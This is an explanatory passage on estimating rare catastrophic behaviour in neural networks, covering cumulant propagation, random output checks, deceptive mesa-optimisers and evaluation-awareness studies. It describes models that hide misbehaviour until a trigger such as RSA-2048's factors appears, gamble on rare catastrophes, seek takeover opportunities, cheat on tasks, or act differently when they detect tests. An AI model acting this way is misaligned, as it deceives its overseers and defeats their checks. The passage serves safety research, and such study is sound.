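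Estimators of this kind rely on assumptions that may be false. In an example by Mike Winer of ARC, the task is to compare how many numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors with how many have an odd number. His estimator assumes that a number is equally likely to fall in either group, and that which group one number falls in is independent of where the others fall. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. Winer concedes that the estimator could perform terribly, but says that if the second assumption is false, someone could correct the estimate by adding a further argument to the explanation.

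### Would an estimator that always returns zero pass?

For rare behaviours, the principle allows so much error that an estimator can meet the accuracy requirement by always returning zero. If a behaviour has probability p, the variance of the checker's output is p(1 − p), so the squared error may be as large as p(1 − p)/N. Always returning zero gives a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is at most 1/(N + 1). That range includes all the cases where sampling would probably find nothing.

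For example, with N = 65,536 and p = 10⁻⁹, the principle allows a squared error of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Always returning zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, about 15,000 times below that limit. Wu and Hilton chose a score based on ratios partly to avoid this problem.

ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on all networks would do much better than sampling on those with a lot of structure, including trained ones, so its case for the principle doesn't depend on the bound being demanding for each rare event. In the example with three conditions, the structure leads directly to a useful estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. ARC's hope is reasonable, but it goes beyond the principle, which could be true even if its estimators were useless for catastrophic behaviour. Evidence that they are useful has to come from measuring the error in their estimates of small probabilities.

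### Estimates for random networks

The best such evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who study networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the whole input distribution through the network instead of individual inputs.

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of quantities vary together. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution differs from one. The method has four steps:

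1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Here each input has average 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants after multiplication by the first table of weights. This step is exact if all the earlier cumulants are.
3. Estimate how the activation function changes the cumulants, and keep only those up to some chosen order.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the average output.

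For example, suppose the input to one unit follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero. Its output then has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. The output isn't a bell curve, since half the values are exactly zero. Including the higher-order cumulants in the calculation for the next layer accounts for some of this difference.

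Keeping more cumulants improves the estimate but takes more computation. A layer with 256 units has 65,536 pairs, 16.8 million triples and 4.3 billion groups of four. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of about the network's width.

For networks of fixed depth and width n, this version provably takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so for large n the new method is faster by a factor of about n. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the required squared error is no larger than about 1/n².

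Wu and colleagues tested their methods on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The best methods beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

For rare events, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple layered networks like these) reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. It used about as much arithmetic as N random samples would need. With a budget of a million samples, for example, this would mean estimating a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%. An estimator that always returned zero would have a relative error of 100%.

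These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the team didn't try to optimize it for real hardware.

The estimates also vary smoothly with the weights, so developers could in principle train a model to lower them. A rare but very harmful event may never occur during ordinary training, so the model would not learn to avoid it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could take the event into account before it happened. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another random network. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

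### Trained networks need an explanation

In a network with random weights, the method can ignore most high-order cumulants because there is no learned structure and they are usually small. Training can make particular ones large, and a method that drops them could miss the rare combination of activations that leads to harm.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, which the method can handle if the network is wide enough. ARC still needs a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Its idea is to keep a running explanation that can be used to choose which high-order cumulants to track. This explanation might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

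The first trained network that ARC seriously tried had one very wide hidden layer, and only its last set of weights was trained. ARC didn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work there, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants more important than low-order ones. In 2025, it reported substantial progress with a different method but no complete solution. ARC also had no estimate competitive with sampling for one of the fully trained AlgZoo models, which has only 432 parameters.

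Even for random networks, matching sampling remains an open problem when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder, because reusing the same weights can create complicated structure by chance.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, and obfuscation can hide structure in finished weights. ARC's second version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that looks for the explanation during training and may take about as long as training does. ARC considers doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. It has shown that this approach works in special cases where there is little or nothing to explain, but not more generally.

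The estimator wouldn't check whether the explanation is correct. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the developers would run the explaining algorithm themselves, and the principle would guarantee accurate estimates on average over the randomness in training. The developers would therefore rely on a theorem that nobody has yet proved for a realistic network.

### When the distribution is known only from samples

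No analysis of a chatbot's weights can reveal how often people want help with homework. Developers have to measure that, which seems to conflict with the rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

Winer applies the rule only to the model, not to the data. Training has heavily optimised the model's weights to make its behaviour look good, and possibly to deceive people. Nobody has optimised the world this way, though attackers might plant misleading data. Winer therefore thinks it is safe to learn about the world from samples, as long as the analysis of the model remains mechanistic.

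In his simplest example, inputs are single numbers from a bell curve with a known variance but unknown average. A researcher estimates the average from T samples, then calculates the expected output of a function f over the resulting curve. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does when the researcher applies f to each sample and averages the results, but it is smaller by a constant factor. For example, if f(x) = x² and the curve has average 1 and variance 1, the squared error is about 4/T instead of 6/T.

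The gain can be much larger for rare events. Suppose the true average is 0, the variance is 1, and the behaviour occurs when x is above 6, which happens about once in a billion inputs. From 10,000 samples, the researcher can estimate the average to within about 0.01, and so calculate the probability of the behaviour to within about 6%, even though the samples almost certainly contain no occurrences of it.

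This works only because the researcher knows that the inputs follow a bell curve. Suppose one input in ten million comes from another source and is always above 6. The true rate of the behaviour is then about 100 times the estimate, but 10,000 samples would include an input from that source only about once in a thousand attempts. A perfect analysis of f wouldn't correct the estimate, because the error is in the description of the inputs.

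The same limit applies to any distribution known only through N samples. Those samples can't rule out a group of dangerous inputs with a total probability well below 1/N, so any estimate far below 1/N depends on an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen. In the vault example, an owner might know exactly how the model responds to a hacked camera but not whether robbers hack cameras once in a billion episodes or once in a trillion.

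Winer accepts that the method needs prior assumptions about the distribution. He mentions that one could treat the data as the output of a generative model, which turns random numbers into realistic examples. ARC has spent little time on this, but he now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions. Any such assumptions must be right about the rarest inputs, for which there is the least evidence in the data.

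## Does deployment ever supply fresh samples from the training distribution?

Strictly speaking, deployment probably never supplies fresh samples from the training distribution, because a deployed model's inputs arrive later than its training data and often come from different people. But if a developer checks a random sample of these inputs, the unchecked inputs are comparable with the checked ones. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued over whether this random checking meets the i.i.d. assumption or replaces it.

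### Differences that a model could notice

Hubinger accepts that i.i.d. data give real guarantees. But he thinks nobody can make the data fully i.i.d. for a model that is looking for differences, because some inputs arrive during training and others during deployment.

He cites Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. In 2020, nobody knew the primes. A model could behave well until they appear in its input, confirm them with a single multiplication, and then misbehave. Developers couldn't test for this by showing the model the primes, because they didn't know them, and made-up ones would fail the check. Filan's day-50 model is easier to expose, since developers can fake a date.

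Hubinger also notes that samples alone don't reveal which distribution they came from. For any training set and any new input outside it, there is a distribution that could have produced the training set and gives the new input any probability you choose. So no test of a single input can show that it came from D. It also follows that good performance on unseen inputs depends partly on which patterns the training procedure favours.

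Shah didn't see why this mattered for safety, because if training favoured the wrong patterns, the model would do badly on held-out data and nobody would deploy it. Hubinger worried that training might favour a deceptive model, which could do well on that data.

### Checking outputs at random

Hubinger was responding to a forecasting proposal by Christiano. One model would search for background assumptions that help a person explain past data, and a second would learn to predict what the person would forecast from those assumptions. Christiano presented this as a way to keep the second model's inputs i.i.d., but Hubinger thought its real advantage was that a person could check any answer, which he called verifiability.

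The checking procedure is simple:

1. Put the model to use and record its inputs and outputs.
2. For each input, use a random number that the model can't predict to decide whether to check the output. Suppose the chance is 1%.
3. Have someone work out independently what the output should have been.
4. Count the failures among the checked outputs.

If a developer checks each input independently with 1% probability, the chance of checking none of the K failures in a batch is 0.99ᴷ, which falls below 5% at K = 299. So if about 10,000 checks on a batch of a million inputs find no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the batch contains at most 298 failures, or 0.03%.

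This is almost exactly what the rule of three gives for 10,000 samples, but the calculation requires no assumption about where the inputs came from. The randomness comes from choosing which inputs to check, so the calculation still holds if the inputs change from day to day or an attacker chooses them.

Shah asked how this differed from testing on held-out data. He thought Hubinger was making i.i.d. samples by randomly splitting the deployment data into a part to check and a part to trust. Hubinger replied that the training data didn't have to match either part. Shah agreed and summarised the difference by saying that a match between training and held-out data makes the model capable, and a match between held-out and deployment data makes it safe.

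Shah seems right about the statistics, since the guarantee is the familiar one. But Hubinger's point is useful in practice, because a developer can get the guarantee without assuming that the world stays the same.

The same method works for detectors. A researcher could store a week of inputs and activations, label a random sample, fit a probe on half of it and measure the probe's errors on the other half. Those error rates would apply to the rest of that week's inputs. They might not apply to next week's, so the researcher would have to keep repeating the checks for as long as people use the model.

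Random checks limit how common failures are, but they don't prevent them. If the checks cover 1% of inputs, a model that fails only once has a 99% chance of going undetected. The RSA-2048 model would be easier to catch if it misbehaved on every input after the primes appeared, because the checks would find a failure after about 100 inputs on average. That would be too late if the first failure disabled the checks.

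The checker must also be able to recognise a failure, which is the usual difficulty with the vault. Hubinger hoped to go further and let the model justify its answer, so that the checker wouldn't need to work out the answer independently. Shah objected that a convincing justification can be wrong. Hubinger shared the concern, but pointed out that other proposals, such as having AIs debate in front of a human judge, already depend on a similar assumption.

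### When a random split is misleading

Random splitting can also overstate a model's accuracy when the data contain near-duplicates. Suppose a model is trained on news articles, with ten nearly identical articles about each event. If a researcher randomly sets aside 20% of the articles for testing, almost every test article will have at least one near-copy in the training set. The model could pass the test by memorizing the events, even if it predicts poorly on new ones.

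The split is still a fair test of how the model handles another article about the same events. But deployment brings new events, so the researcher should treat each event as one sample and keep all its articles on the same side of the split. Tsatsos did something similar by keeping related prompts together. Removing exact copies is easy, but it leaves reworded ones.

Near-duplicates also weaken the bounds on rare behaviours. A million articles covering 100,000 events may provide only 100,000 independent chances to see a behaviour that depends on the event. If the behaviour never appears, the 95% upper bound on its rate is three in 100,000, not three in a million. Similarly, a probe's million training activations may come from only 1,000 conversations.

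### When misbehaviour starts to pay

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that searches for actions that serve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers used in training. The usual fear about mesa-optimisers is deceptive alignment. A researcher asked Hubinger whether this fear depends on separating training from deployment, since developers could keep training the model while people used it.

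Hubinger replied that the analysis hardly changes. At step t, such a model has learned from steps 1 to t − 1 and must act on a new input, just as if its developers had trained it on those steps and then deployed it. The developers can use later training to correct a bad action only if the action leaves them able to. The questioner still thought that the threat of quick correction might discourage a deceptive model from acting. Hubinger agreed that it might, but he wasn't sure that delay was good, because early misbehaviour gives people a warning while they can still recover.

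A deceptive model could also gamble by misbehaving at a very low, constant rate, as ARC's tail risk report describes. One reader of Christiano's forecasting proposal imagined a model that trains on N answers and then gives 10N more in deployment, where each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic. The model has about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophe, and then a 63% chance of causing at least one in deployment. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate solution.

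Gambling is risky for the model, though, so it would do better to wait for a good opportunity. Hubinger considers the i.i.d. case extremely hard to achieve because a model may move from situations where it can't gain by turning against its developers to situations where it can. Developers can't safely include real opportunities for a takeover in the training data. They can include imitations, but these help only if the model can't distinguish them from real ones.

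### Can models tell tests from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a sharp rise in it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed evaluation awareness in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they added it. A failure rate measured on a model that recognises the test may therefore be too low.

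OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite error in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in similar real tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

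The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The real tasks only roughly matched the tests, and the study covered only six models.

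Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore help a developer choose between models, even if they don't give a reliable failure rate for any of them.

A later experiment suggests that some models now behave differently when a prompt merely mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task.

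Models may be able to detect tests more often than they mention them. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* notes that Claude Opus 4.8 mentions a test about 21% of the time, but when given one test transcript and one real one, it can pick out the test 79% of the time. For randomly chosen pairs, this equals an AUC of 0.79. The post argues that even a slight suspicion could change a model's behaviour considerably.

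Reading a model's internals can reveal evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in its output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

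These results also matter for probes. If a deception probe is trained on test transcripts, the activations may reflect the model's belief that it is being tested as well as the deception itself. The probe's error rates on new test transcripts may therefore not hold in deployment, where that belief is less common.

*Deployment Awareness* argues that the greater danger is a model that recognises when nobody is testing it. Such a model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real, without ever needing to recognise a test. An average such as the 79% figure is a poor measure of this danger, because a model that is usually unsure may still occasionally meet an input that makes it confident.

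Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. OpenAI has different models continue the same anonymised conversations, and uses another model to simulate the responses of any software tools they call. An inconsistent tool response can still reveal the simulation. OpenAI adds that more capable models are better at noticing such flaws, so newer models may recognise a test as artificial even if earlier ones did not.

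In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) suggest making real use look more like a test. Igor Ivanov, commenting on an online forum, thinks it would be acceptable for models to suspect tests all the time, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. This would remove the cue that separates the two, but a model could still gamble that an input is real, and real opportunities to do harm might remain recognisable.

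### When retraining is enough

Developers may be able to tolerate a distribution shift if no single decision matters much. Christiano calls such a situation low-stakes, meaning that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the model may do badly until its developers retrain it on the new ones. If each bad decision does little harm, the total harm in the meantime is also small.

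His formal version uses three quantities. The number of decisions is T. The most that one decision can cost, if the AI behaves well afterwards, is ρ (rho). The delay k is the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can train it on the latest data. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than

ρk√T.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $1 and retraining lags by 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the formula allows a loss of $1 million over a million decisions. That is $1 per decision, which is already the maximum, so the formula guarantees nothing. Over ten billion decisions, it allows $100 million, or one cent per decision. The allowed average keeps falling because the allowed total grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

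Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind when the training problem is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and said that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. He likes the low-stakes assumption partly because it is about the situation rather than the AI, so researchers can't satisfy it by assuming that their system is well behaved.

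The argument works better for a vault of cheap stones than for a vault with one irreplaceable diamond. If robbers find a new way to hack the cameras, the owner of the stones loses a few, labels the new cases and retrains the detector. But the first successful robbery would take the diamond, and retraining can't recover it. The argument also fails if the AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, because retraining may then be impossible.

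Retraining also needs correct feedback, and an inspector who is fooled by fake stones can't give it. One reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that the model no longer has to generalise far beyond its training data, but the training signal has to be correct for every new kind of input.

Christiano thinks low-stakes situations can be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand what each piece was for.
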